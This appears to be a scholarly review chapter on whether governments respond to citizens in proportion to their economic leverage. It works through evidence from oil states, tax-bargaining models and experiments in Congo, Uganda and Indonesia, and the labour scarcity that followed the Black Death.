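A fair test would estimate responsiveness separately for each group, country and period, as the amount by which the chance of adoption rises with the group's support. It would then relate that figure, R, to the group's leverage, L, and its voting power, V:

R = β₁L + β₂V + β₃(L × V) + group effect + country effect + error

V could be the share of the group that votes in elections the government might lose. The group and country effects, known as *fixed effects*, give each group and each country its own baseline, so the comparison doesn't depend on permanent differences, such as Denmark being better governed than Chad.

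β₃, the *interaction*, shows whether votes can replace need. If V runs from 0 to 1, a one-unit fall in leverage costs a voteless group β₁ and a fully enfranchised group β₁ + β₃. With β₁ at 0.4 and β₃ at −0.4, the vote protects people completely. With β₃ at +0.4, they lose twice as much as the voteless, because their votes also count for less as their leverage falls.

The three versions of the link predict different results.

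| Version | Effect of current leverage | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Positive and equally large at high and low leverage, including among voters | No sudden drop, and past leverage adds nothing |
| Threshold | Near zero above some level | A large drop below that level |
| Persistence | Positive while a group is winning rights, near zero afterwards | A group's past peak in leverage predicts R today |

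Under the proportional version, β₁ is positive and β₁ + β₃V stays positive even where V is high. Under the persistence version, β₁ may be positive among the voteless, but β₁ + β₃V should be close to zero for groups whose rights are secure. To detect a threshold, researchers need to add a variable that marks when leverage is below the suspected level. If no group in the data has fallen below that level, a threshold will look the same as persistence. To test persistence fully, researchers also need to add each group's peak leverage, using data that go back to when the group was still gaining leverage.

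Reverse causation is a serious problem for any such test. A government that builds schools gets more skilled workers and more tax revenue, so responsiveness can create leverage. Measuring leverage a few years earlier helps only a little, because schooling policies last for decades. Better evidence comes from changes in leverage that the government did not cause, such as those that follow an oil discovery or a plague.

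Leaving an institution out of the equation can also bias the results. A capable civil service collects more income tax and runs better hospitals, which makes taxation look like the cause of good hospitals. Country effects remove this problem only if each country's civil service stays equally capable over the period studied.

The state can also shape what people want. Propaganda may persuade citizens to favour what the government already plans, and people may stop asking for what they never get. Both raise the measured agreement between opinion and policy without making the government more responsive. In a dictatorship, people may also hide their views from pollsters. Researchers can reduce these problems by checking whether opinion changed before policy did and by comparing policy with needs such as untreated illness.

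Finally, random error in measuring leverage (L) usually pulls β₁ towards zero, which is also what the persistence version predicts for people with secure rights. A researcher could therefore conclude that people's rights are safe without leverage when the measure was too noisy to show its effect.

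## Oil states: government when revenue does not come from citizens

If rulers respond to people because they depend on people's taxes and labour, a ruler who gains oil revenue should respond less. Oil revenue is also closer than most income to the outside shock that a fair test requires, because no government chooses what lies under its territory. Governments do, however, influence how hard companies look for oil and how fast they pump it.

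Beblawi's Gulf monarchies provided good public services but little political say, and researchers have mostly studied the two outcomes separately.

### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by national output, and allowed for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A rise in oil reliance of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) lowered a country's democracy score by 0.49 on a ten-point scale over five years. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points.

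Poor countries lost the most. By Ross's estimates, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 a head, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops did not have this effect. That fits the leverage argument, because farming needs many more workers than oil does to earn the same amount, and most of the money goes to private sellers.

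Ross considered several ways oil could have this effect. Governments with oil can tax lightly, and people who pay little tax may demand little say in government. They can spend heavily on patronage, which buys consent and weakens the demand for change. They can also pay for soldiers and police to put that demand down, which makes it more dangerous to refuse consent. Only the first is strictly a loss of economic leverage, because citizens no longer supply revenue they could withhold.

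To compare them, Ross added a measure of each to the model and checked how much oil's apparent effect shrank. If oil works by keeping taxes low, its apparent effect should shrink once the model includes taxes. The tax measure was the share of government revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services, which is close to fiscal dependence. Each extra ten percentage points was associated with a democracy score about 0.2 points higher, and including the measure shrank oil's apparent effect by 17%. Including government spending shrank it by 7% and military spending by 6%, though the evidence that military spending mattered at all was borderline.

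Of the three explanations, taxation accounted for the most of oil's effect, but most of that effect remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross allowed taxes two or three years to have an effect, instead of one. The bargains Tilly described between rulers and taxpayers took decades, so a link that disappears within three years does not look much like them.

A larger problem is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross gave each country its own baseline, a result he reports in a footnote. The apparent effect of oil may therefore reflect older differences between countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there.

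Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built their challenge on this point in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. In their main model, which covered 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also examined, one at a time, 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resources may have harmed democracy in eight of them and seemed to have helped it in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

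Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to both parts. The country-by-country exercise had no control group. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster, so the oil states' gains do not show that oil was harmless.

Andersen and Ross also objected that using two centuries of data obscures the period that matters. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

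The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy changed at about the same time.

| Period | Little or no oil | Oil income above $100 a head |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

The later rates add up over time. A dictatorship with a 3.70% chance of becoming a democracy each year from 1981 to 2002 would have had about a 56% chance of doing so at some point in that period. At 1.56% a year, the chance would have been about 29%.

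This timing is some of the better evidence for the leverage argument. Countries produced the same kind of oil before and after the 1970s, but the difference appeared only once governments could fund themselves from it. However, the price of oil also rose sharply in that decade, so governments received a larger share of a much larger sum. Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove what part nationalization played without better data on when each country took control of its oil.

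Their estimates of the effect vary considerably with the starting date. With country baselines, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Even with a favourable date, they calculate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in producers' scores. Oil may slow democratization without being the main factor.

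Ranjit Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (2017) offers another explanation for the conflicting results. Researchers commonly drop any country and year with missing data, and poor dictatorships have more missing data than most countries. When Lall filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the harmful effect reappeared, mainly for the period after the 1970s. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association overall. Pooling reduces the influence of any single odd result but does not correct flaws that the studies share.

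In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argue that particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa produced a pattern that others have mistaken for a worldwide effect of oil. Ross's original results lend them some support. Oil's effect fell by about 40% when Ross controlled for other differences that set the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa apart, and by about 60% when he used the Arabian Peninsula instead of the wider Middle East. It remained statistically significant in both tests. Because so much of the world's oil is in one region, it may never be possible to separate the effect of oil completely from that of the region.

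Oil income has probably helped dictatorships survive since the 1970s, by an uncertain and perhaps modest amount. There is much less reason to think it topples democracies. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on existing democracies, of which Norway is the usual example. Wiens's model predicted this difference between dictatorships and democracies.

### When oil runs down, and when it arrives

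If oil revenue makes rulers less responsive because they no longer need citizens, they should become more responsive when that revenue falls and they need citizens again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross 2022), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, is the closest test of this so far. It followed 36 countries whose oil output per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years.

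The researchers used V-Dem's electoral democracy index, gave each country its own baseline and removed the average trend among the oil producers. Scores were flat in the ten years before the peak and began to rise right after it. On a scale of 0 to 100, they were about 7 points higher after ten years and 9 points higher after fifteen, with a margin of error on the latter from roughly 3 to 15 points. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries scored higher than their baselines and the general trend would predict.

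Within this average, countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points in fifteen years, while those that peaked earlier gained about 8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The later peaks are a fairer test of the theory, because the study dates peaks by barrels per person, not by oil revenue. Qatar peaked in 1973 and Saudi Arabia in 1974, just as the price of oil was multiplying. Their governments grew richer while output per person fell, so they had no new reason to need their citizens.

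Andersen and colleagues show that total government revenue fell by about 10% of national output within ten years of those peaks, in the 27 countries with data. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. State violence did not change much in the first decade and then declined. But the study did not measure whether governments began to tax their people more, so it does not show that they came to depend on citizens again. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that rulers may give way to opponents they can no longer afford to buy off, even if they don't need anybody's taxes.

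The collapse of communist rule across Eastern Europe around 1990 also makes the result harder to interpret. The 36 countries include Albania, Hungary and Romania, whose oil output had peaked before then, and Hungary was among the largest gainers. Removing the average trend among oil producers does not remove the effect of a revolution that swept one region, including neighbours with hardly any oil. The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis without 13 countries that had a coup, war or other upheaval close to their peak, but Albania, Hungary and Romania were not among the 13 removed.

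The gains also look smaller when these countries are compared with ones that never produced oil. The countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind the non-producers before their peaks. Afterwards they stopped falling behind but did not clearly catch up, and they remained much less democratic.

Guyana has gone through the opposite change. In 2015, ExxonMobil found oil off the coast of this South American country of about 800,000 people, and production began in December 2019. Oil revenue more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. Guyana's democracy score has fallen since 2018, which looks like a typical example of oil damaging a young democracy.

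*Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) argues that the textbook account is wrong about Guyana, where the political crisis began before the oil money arrived. The government lost a vote of confidence in December 2018, then spent more than a year delaying the election that the constitution required. When it lost that election in March 2020, officials aligned with it altered the count in the largest district, and the president took five months to concede. Guyana gives the presidency to whichever party list wins the most votes, and its two main parties draw their support largely from different ethnic groups, so the loser is shut out of power. The party that refused to leave had also rigged elections decades earlier. A former auditor general told Swenson and Schmoll, "Oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same", and most of the 11 people they interviewed traced the crisis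 to these older problems.

Oil may still have played a part despite the sequence of events, because politicians knew the money was coming and may have clung to office for that reason. Swenson and Schmoll consider this possibility but find the older causes more convincing. They also look for direct signs of repression and patronage. Police spending grew more slowly than the overall budget, and the share of the workforce in public jobs barely changed, from 22% in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021. The jobs figure is weak evidence because it ends little more than a year after oil production began.

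In 2024 Guyana's government announced free university tuition, lower electricity bills and cash grants of $1,000. The next year it won re-election with a larger majority, and a new party that promised people more of the oil money came second. The grants could be patronage, but they could equally be the result of parties competing for the votes of people whose taxes the state needs less each year. If so, elections gave the government the reason to serve citizens that, according to the leverage argument, comes from taxation. It will take many more years of oil to tell whether that lasts.

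### Why some oil rulers provide welfare

Theories of material welfare in oil states start from the fact that revenue does not come from citizens, but they reach opposite predictions. Writers in Beblawi's tradition expect *mass co-optation*, in which rulers use oil money to buy the public's acceptance with schools, clinics and jobs. Several mathematical models instead predict theft by a small elite, because a ruler with oil has little use for the extra tax that a healthy, educated population would pay, and educated people are better at organizing against the government. These models are close to the purest form of the leverage argument.

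Statistical studies have not settled whether oil income harms health and schooling. Most find that it goes with worse results in both, but many of them compare countries at the same level of national income, which is misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that oil lifts a country's income from $2,000 to $20,000 a head in ten years. Such a study compares it with countries that took a century of industrial growth to reach $20,000, so it will seem to have few hospitals even if oil money has doubled their number. A few studies avoid this mistake and find that resource income improves health and education on average.

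*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) asks why oil states differ so much from each other. It begins with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had a single autocratic ruler for decades from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, which was still higher than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

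The comparison is loose, partly because the article labels the Omani figures child mortality and the others infant mortality, which usually mean deaths before age five and before age one. If those labels are right, the true gap is even wider, because infant deaths are only part of child deaths. A more important difference is that Oman had oil revenue throughout the period, whereas Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. Both countries cut deaths by about 150 per thousand, which was 94% of Oman's starting level and 59% of Equatorial Guinea's. Even so, after some fifteen years of great oil wealth, about one child in nine was still dying in Equatorial Guinea.

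Oman's history is better evidence than the comparison, because its government changed its policies while the country kept producing oil. Companies found oil there in the mid-1960s, under Sultan Said bin Taimur, who declined to share the proceeds. He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Said believed that schooling led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". His conduct closely matched the models of elite theft.

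A left-wing revolt began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 its leaders wanted to overthrow the whole government, and their main grievance was that the country remained poor despite its new oil wealth. A second group began fighting in northern towns in 1970. In July of that year the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing, believing that development would prevent a revolution. Pupil numbers rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by December, and the number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Total government spending more than doubled in 1971, and oil income was growing so fast that Qaboos could expand the army as well.

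Eibl and Hertog conclude from this that an oil ruler has little reason to provide welfare unless a mass movement aims to take over the central government. Oil revenue then lets the ruler fund welfare in response. A separatist movement should have less effect, since better clinics nationwide will not satisfy people who want their own state. A threatened ruler without oil may have to choose between paying soldiers and funding schools.

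They tested this worldwide with a method called *synthetic control*. For each country that faced a serious threat, they combined unthreatened countries into a composite that had followed the same path before the threat began. The gap between the country and its composite over the next fifteen years is the estimated effect of the threat.

| Outcome | Oil-rich, threat to central government | Oil-rich, separatist threat | Oil-poor, threat to central government |
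|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary enrolment (percentage points) | +15.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Primary enrolment (percentage points) | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 |
| Equal access to health care (0–4 scale) | +0.25 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Equal access to education (0–4 scale) | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.09 |

Oil-rich governments that faced a threat to their central rule improved on every measure, and no other group did. The large gain in access to education under separatist threats doesn't fit the theory, though it comes from only five countries. Even the results in the first column are based on only seven to sixteen countries, depending on the outcome. The pattern holds when Eibl and Hertog exclude the Middle East and North Africa, so it isn't due to Arab history alone. It holds for threats from left-wing movements but not from religious or right-wing ones, perhaps because only the left demanded redistribution.

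Threats do not arise at random, and neglect may itself provoke them. The synthetic comparison helps with this problem because the threatened and unthreatened countries had been on similar paths beforehand. Eibl and Hertog say that their design cannot test whether oil rulers who face no threat treat their people worse than rulers without oil do. The claim that unthreatened oil rulers neglect their people, which is half of the argument, therefore rests mainly on cases like Said's Oman.

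These findings count against any claim that rulers provide welfare only to people whose work or taxes they need. The Dhofar rebels had almost no economic leverage, because they could not stop the oil and the sultan did not live on their taxes. But they could overthrow him, and his successor built schools and clinics to prevent an overthrow. Chinese county governments were responding to a milder form of the same danger when they answered more letters that mentioned collective action.

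Qaboos's forces had defeated the rebels by 1976, but Oman still provides generous public services. This looks like the persistence version, with fear of revolt in place of economic leverage. But some of that fear may remain. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes last partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around.

None of this gave Omanis much political say. Oman's average democracy score was in the lowest tenth of the oil producers that Andersen and colleagues studied, alongside Angola, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Eibl and Hertog think oil rulers provide welfare in place of political say because services such as clinics use up only a small part of the oil money, while a parliament might take control of all of it.

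### Gulf taxes after 2014

When the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to around $30 in early 2016, the Gulf monarchies raised the prices of fuel, electricity and water, which they had long subsidized. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced a 5% value added tax in 2018, and Bahrain and Oman followed. Saudi Arabia tripled its rate to 15% in 2020. If taxation creates a demand for representation, residents should have gained more political say.

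The tax has not led to an elected national parliament in Saudi Arabia. Within days of introducing it, the king ordered a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $270) for state employees, so the government responded to discontent with money and kept control over policy. Qatar held its first election for most of its advisory council in 2021, then abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024. Kuwait had the region's strongest elected parliament, which often resisted cuts to benefits, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years.

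According to Ross, the political scientist John Waterbury argued in 1994 that heavy taxation in the Middle East had often produced revolts but had not turned into pressure for democracy. But Ross also cites research on Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to stronger demands for representation in the 1980s.

The Gulf reforms are only a weak test of the taxation argument. Oil remained the main source of revenue for most of these governments, and prices recovered in 2021 and 2022. Foreign workers, who have no claim to political rights, pay the new tax along with citizens. Shoppers also find it hard to withhold a sales tax, so they might gain little leverage even if governments came to depend on it much more. The reforms show that a ruler can begin to tax people without giving them any say in government, at least while oil still provides most of the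 revenue.

Gulf governments can also learn what citizens want without letting them decide. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) reports two experiments in which Qataris chose between competing subsidies and kinds of public spending. Their choices showed a clear and reliable order of priorities. A ruler with such a list could cut the benefits that people value least. This would make policy more responsive to what citizens want without giving them any more power to object.

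## Taxation: whether paying for government buys a say in it

New taxes did not give Gulf citizens more political say, but oil still funded most government spending there. Taxation could give people influence in two ways. In the *demand mechanism*, people who pay for government watch it more closely and object more when it wastes their money. In *tax bargaining*, rulers who need revenue offer people a say, or policies they like, to get them to pay.

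Tax bargaining depends on taxpayers' economic leverage, whereas the demand mechanism depends on how people feel about their money and could operate even if the government had plenty of other income. But a ruler with no reason to listen can ignore louder demands. Researchers have tested what citizens demand much more often than what officials concede.

### Why movable wealth gets a hearing

*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) sets out the standard model of tax bargaining, developed with the rise of Western Europe's parliaments in mind. A ruler wants revenue, but people can reduce what they pay by moving or hiding their assets. They are more willing to pay if the ruler defers to their policy preferences, so the extra revenue can outweigh what the ruler gives up on policy. The more mobile people's assets are, the better the bargain they can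 get.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A king must decide how far to open the ports to foreign goods, on a scale p from 0 (closed), which landowners want, to 1 (fully open), which merchants want. Landowners pay 100 in tax when they get their way, and merchants pay 50. Both groups evade more as policy moves away from what they want, but landowners cannot hide a field, so their payments fall much less:

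Revenue = 100 × (1 − 0.1p²) + 50 × (1 − 0.6(1 − p)²)

| Ports | Landowners pay | Merchants pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (p = 0) | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Three-quarters open (p = 0.75) | 94.4 | 48.1 | 142.5 |
| Fully open (p = 1) | 90 | 50 | 140 |

The king collects the most revenue when the ports are three-quarters open. Each group's influence on the decision is what it pays multiplied by how easily it can evade taxes, which is 100 × 0.1 = 10 for landowners and 50 × 0.6 = 30 for merchants. Landowners therefore supply about two-thirds of the revenue but have only a quarter of the influence, and they would have none if they could not evade at all.

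Measuring fiscal dependence would not capture this difference in influence. Under the model, a few AI firms that could move abroad might have more say in government than millions of employees whose tax is deducted from their wages.

The English levy on movables, meaning personal property such as livestock, grain and merchandise, is the medieval tax that best fits the model. Owners could hide or undervalue these goods much more easily than land, so the king had good reason to seek their consent. Assemblies granted these taxes, as Willard describes in *Parliamentary taxes on personal property, 1290 to 1334*. In *How merchant towns shaped parliaments*, Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer followed 554 English towns over eight centuries and found a related pattern. The king's centralized tax collection worked badly, towns gained the right to govern themselves, and self-government led to seats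 in parliament.

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that bargaining does not explain how parliament began. English kings ordered communities to send representatives with full power to commit them, so that nobody at home could later reject what the representatives had agreed to. Only a strong king could enforce such an order.

King John had been extracting huge sums from his barons for almost two decades when they rebelled and won Magna Carta from him in 1215, so the charter was less of a bargain with a ruler short of money than it looks. Only two of its 63 articles concerned taxation, and later reissues dropped both. By 1400, parliament had asked kings forty times to reconfirm the charter when they wanted taxes, so parliament was mostly granting taxes in return for promises that kings had already broken.

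Boucoyannis also challenges the idea that movable wealth was decisive. Towns in the Spanish kingdom of León sent representatives from the late 1180s, long before English towns did. But where rulers could not tax the nobility, nobles had little reason to support the assemblies, and townspeople alone were too weak to resist the crown. England's parliament lasted because it included great landowners, whose wealth was mainly immovable.

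The findings on merchant towns could still hold if this objection is right. A strong crown may explain why England had an effective parliament, while problems with tax collection explain which towns won seats in it. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may matter once such an institution exists. But rulers who needed money did not always make concessions. According to the historian Gerald Harriss, the kings of England and France made similar demands on their subjects in the fourteenth century. Taxation gave parliament a central role in England, but in France it eventually strengthened absolute monarchy.

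### What people do when the state asks them to pay

In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, badly needed money. The province had lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to the finance minister, 40% of its revenue. The government sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods to register property owners and ask them for a tax. For most owners it was about $2 a year, roughly the median household's daily income. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax office, and almost none did.

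*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) compared the two groups across 356 neighbourhoods. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made people about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a 31% increase that implies a rise from about 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time, so participation is stronger evidence than a survey answer. The effect showed no sign of fading over the eight months or so between tax collection and measurement.

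Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people registered as taxpayers were more likely to take part. But people who paid were no more likely to take part than those who did not, which fits poorly with the idea that paying makes people feel entitled to something in return. Weigel thinks bargaining is a better explanation, since many people at the meetings offered to pay in future if the government provided more. One person complained about erosion and asked, "why should we pay?" But some people who had already paid also took part, although they had nothing left to withhold that year.

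The experiment shows citizens trying to bargain, but Weigel did not test whether the government gave them what they asked for. Their leverage was also small, since even after the campaign the property tax brought in just under 5% of the provincial government's revenue.

*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) removed bargaining. In games played for real money in Kampala, Uganda, a "leader" divided a fund of 1,000 shillings with a "citizen", who could pay a small sum to have the leader fined. The fund came either from a tax on the citizen's wage or from an outside grant. Each player had the same amount in both versions by the time the leader divided the fund.

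On average, the 296 citizens wanted at least 408 shillings when the fund was a grant and about 460 when it came from their own tax. Martin attributes the difference to *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losing money more than missing out on the same amount. The citizens could not refuse the tax, and they gained nothing by punishing a leader they would not meet again. The game therefore tests the demand mechanism alone, without leverage.

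Later games suggest that people may demand more of a government even without being taxed, if they feel that its money belongs to them. In *Owning It*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) told some Ugandan players that half of a fund from oil or foreign aid was theirs, although they never held the money. This raised the smallest share they would accept, on a scale of 0 to 10, by 0.44 for oil and 0.40 for aid, about as much as taxing players did (0.42).

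*Owning It* also includes an experiment within a survey of 2,514 Ugandans. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment increased people's sense of ownership over public money but did not significantly change their political action, except among those who felt they had little political influence.

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment with 1,863 people in an Indonesian district funded largely by oil money and central government transfers. Some paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's revenue came from taxes. Others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and more likely to use a postcard campaign to express dissatisfaction with the incumbent, both by roughly five or six percentage points. It was not more willing to participate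 in politics overall. Paler also tested whether people felt more powerful when they thought the government depended on their taxes, as tax bargaining would suggest, and found no evidence that they did.

Once Paler told people how the district had actually spent its money, the windfall group cared just as much about misuse as the tax group. Information may therefore produce some of the effect that people usually credit to taxation. A 2022 rerun of Paler's analysis with the original data and code, listed in FORRT's atlas of replications, reproduced seven of eight claims. The rerun checked only the calculations, so it does not show that the result would recur elsewhere.

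Larger samples offer less support for a special effect of taxes. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave representative samples of citizens in Ghana and Uganda the chance to sign petitions and donate money to have government spending monitored (*Taxation without Representation?*). About half did so, and people were no more likely to act when the money came from taxes than when it came from oil or aid. A later version of the study, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), offers two possible reasons. People may feel that all public money is theirs, and they may hardly notice a value added tax that is included in the price of what they buy.

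Alvarado and colleagues tested both ideas in Peruvian villages that receive a share of mining revenue. They told villagers that their local budget came either from local taxes or from mining, while keeping its stated size the same, and encouraged some of them to think of the money as their own. This encouragement had a slight effect, and only when the money was said to come from taxes and the villagers reported paying at least two kinds of tax. Those villagers became more willing to say they would monitor the government, but not to take more demanding action.

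The Peruvian experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that more demanding citizens improve government. Among people who sent their mayor a message, those who heard that the budget came from taxes were more likely to ask for private benefits. Granting these requests would have made the government more responsive to those individuals without necessarily improving schools or roads.

### What officials do with the money

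Martin describes a small case from the Ugandan town of Lira, where market vendors' fees were an important source of local revenue. In 2012 the city stopped collecting the market's rubbish, so the vendors dumped buckets of it outside city hall and threatened to do the same at councillors' homes. Collection quickly resumed. The vendors argued that they deserved better for their taxes, but officials may have given in because of the rubbish rather than the risk of losing revenue, since Martin does not report that the vendors withheld their fees.

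Brazil's federal transfers to municipalities jump when their population crosses fixed thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini, Perotti and Tabellini, 2013) compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, which should be alike except for the money. Larger transfers led to more corruption and weaker candidates for mayor. Without a comparison with taxes, however, the cause could be the amount of money rather than the fact that politicians did not have to collect it.

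*Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (Gadenne, 2017) compares how Brazilian municipalities used extra tax revenue with how they used extra grants. The municipalities joined a programme at different times that helped them collect local taxes, so Gadenne could track what changed as their revenue rose. The extra tax revenue improved the quantity and quality of school infrastructure, but increases in grants that municipalities were equally free to spend had no such effect. Because the municipalities chose when to join, mayors who already planned to build schools may have joined sooner to raise the money.

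In *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023), Luis Martínez compared Colombian property tax revenue, which rises when the government updates its land register, with oil royalties, which move with the world oil price. Martínez found that extra tax revenue improved local public services more than a similar increase in royalties did. Reviewing this research, Alvarado and colleagues conclude that windfalls in some Latin American countries increased corruption and patronage but not public goods, whereas taxes did increase public goods.

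These municipal studies come closer than the games to measuring responsiveness because they record what governments delivered, but they do not show why tax money did more good. Some of their results also fit poorly with Bates and Lien's model. Land and buildings cannot move, and better registers make them harder to hide, so under the model their owners should have lost bargaining power, yet services improved. Voters who noticed a larger tax bill may have expected more from their mayors, in which case the demand mechanism would have worked through elections.

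Tax money may also be easier to plan with. A mayor can more easily hire teachers with revenue that will probably arrive every year than with royalties that may halve when the oil price falls. In Indonesia, a permanent increase in a general grant improved local services much more than temporary changes in an oil and gas grant. Local taxpayers funded neither grant, so how long revenue lasts can matter even without local taxation.

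Comparisons between countries cannot separate these explanations either. Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal assembled better revenue data for *Taxation, Non-tax Revenue and Democracy* (2018) and found that governments relying more on taxes and less on other income tended to be more democratic. This pattern could come from citizens' demands, rulers' concessions or the effects of oil on dictatorships. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), Ross found that democratization followed higher taxes relative to government spending. If so, people may react more to poor value for money than to the amount they pay.

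Rulers who face angry taxpayers can also stop taxing them. Uganda's graduated tax fell on every adult man, and those who failed to pay could go to jail. The government abolished it in 2006 after the opposition made it a rallying point. In *Understanding Taxation in Uganda*, Martin (2023) argues that the expansion of democracy led the government to drop several important taxes. Abolishing the graduated tax gave voters something they wanted, but it also removed a reason for citizens to watch the government. A ruler with oil or aid can give up a tax much more easily than one who depends on taxes.

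### Source, size and visibility

The source of revenue seems to matter less to citizens than rentier state theory assumes. Ghanaians and Ugandans cared as much about oil and aid revenue as about taxes, and Indonesians reacted to misused windfalls once they knew about them. In Kananga, a visit from a tax collector changed people's behaviour whether or not they paid. Visibility and a sense of ownership explain these results better than payment does.

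Visibility may also explain why some taxes have little political effect. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found that governments that rely on indirect taxes, such as sales taxes, tend to be less accountable than those that rely on direct ones, such as income tax. They argue that people notice indirect taxes less. But bargaining could produce the same pattern, since it is also hard for people to refuse to pay sales taxes.

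In Brazil and Colombia, tax money improved services more than other revenue did, so the size of the budget cannot explain the whole difference in what officials deliver. The source of the revenue, or something that usually comes with it, also matters there. The best candidate explanations are that tax income is steadier and that voters notice the tax, and neither requires the government to fear that people will stop paying.

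There is much less evidence for tax bargaining itself, and most of it is historical. A direct test would vary how badly a government needs a tax while keeping the tax equally visible to taxpayers, then record what officials concede. None of these experiments did this. Their results make it plausible that a visible tax would keep citizens watchful even after the government had found other income, but they are no reason to expect officials to listen if those citizens had no vote.

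## Labour scarcity: why it freed some workers and bound others

Merchants could bargain with a medieval king because they could hide their goods from him. Most peasants had little to withhold except their labour, which suddenly became scarce in the mid-fourteenth century.

The Black Death killed an estimated 30 to 60% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. Landowners had as much land as before but far fewer people to work it. If those in power treat people better the more they need them, the survivors' lives should have improved across the continent. They did improve in western Europe, where *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) describes about 250 years of higher real wages and a reduction in what peasants owed their lords.

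English landowners tried to stop wages from rising. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered people to accept the wages paid before the plague, and made it an offence to leave an employer before the agreed term ended. But employers who risked losing a harvest had good reason to pay more than the law allowed, and wages rose anyway. Serfdom, under which peasants owed their lord unpaid work and could not move away without permission, had largely disappeared from England by about 1500.

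In much of eastern Europe, landlords badly needed peasants and instead took away their freedom to leave. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how serfdom survived and grew harsher in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, and in most of eastern-central Europe. This became known as the *second serfdom*. Russian peasants were free to move before 1550 but were serfs a hundred years later.

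### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

The economist Evsey Domar thought that labour scarcity could itself produce serfdom. His paper *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, final version 1970) starts from a country where good land is free to anyone who will farm it.

Say a family there can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own farm. It will not work for a landowner for less than 100, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left over, so owning land brings in no income. Owning peasants does, because if the government forbids the family to leave and it can survive on 40 sacks, its lord can take up to 60.

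Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, but few landowners who lived on rent. Russia had free land and idle landowners, and its peasants lost their freedom. Once population growth has made land scarce, landowners can live on rent from free tenants and have little reason to own workers. Domar wrote that slaves in a crowded country "become free provided they stay poor". If an extra worker adds only 45 sacks, a free labourer costs hardly more than a serf and needs less watching.

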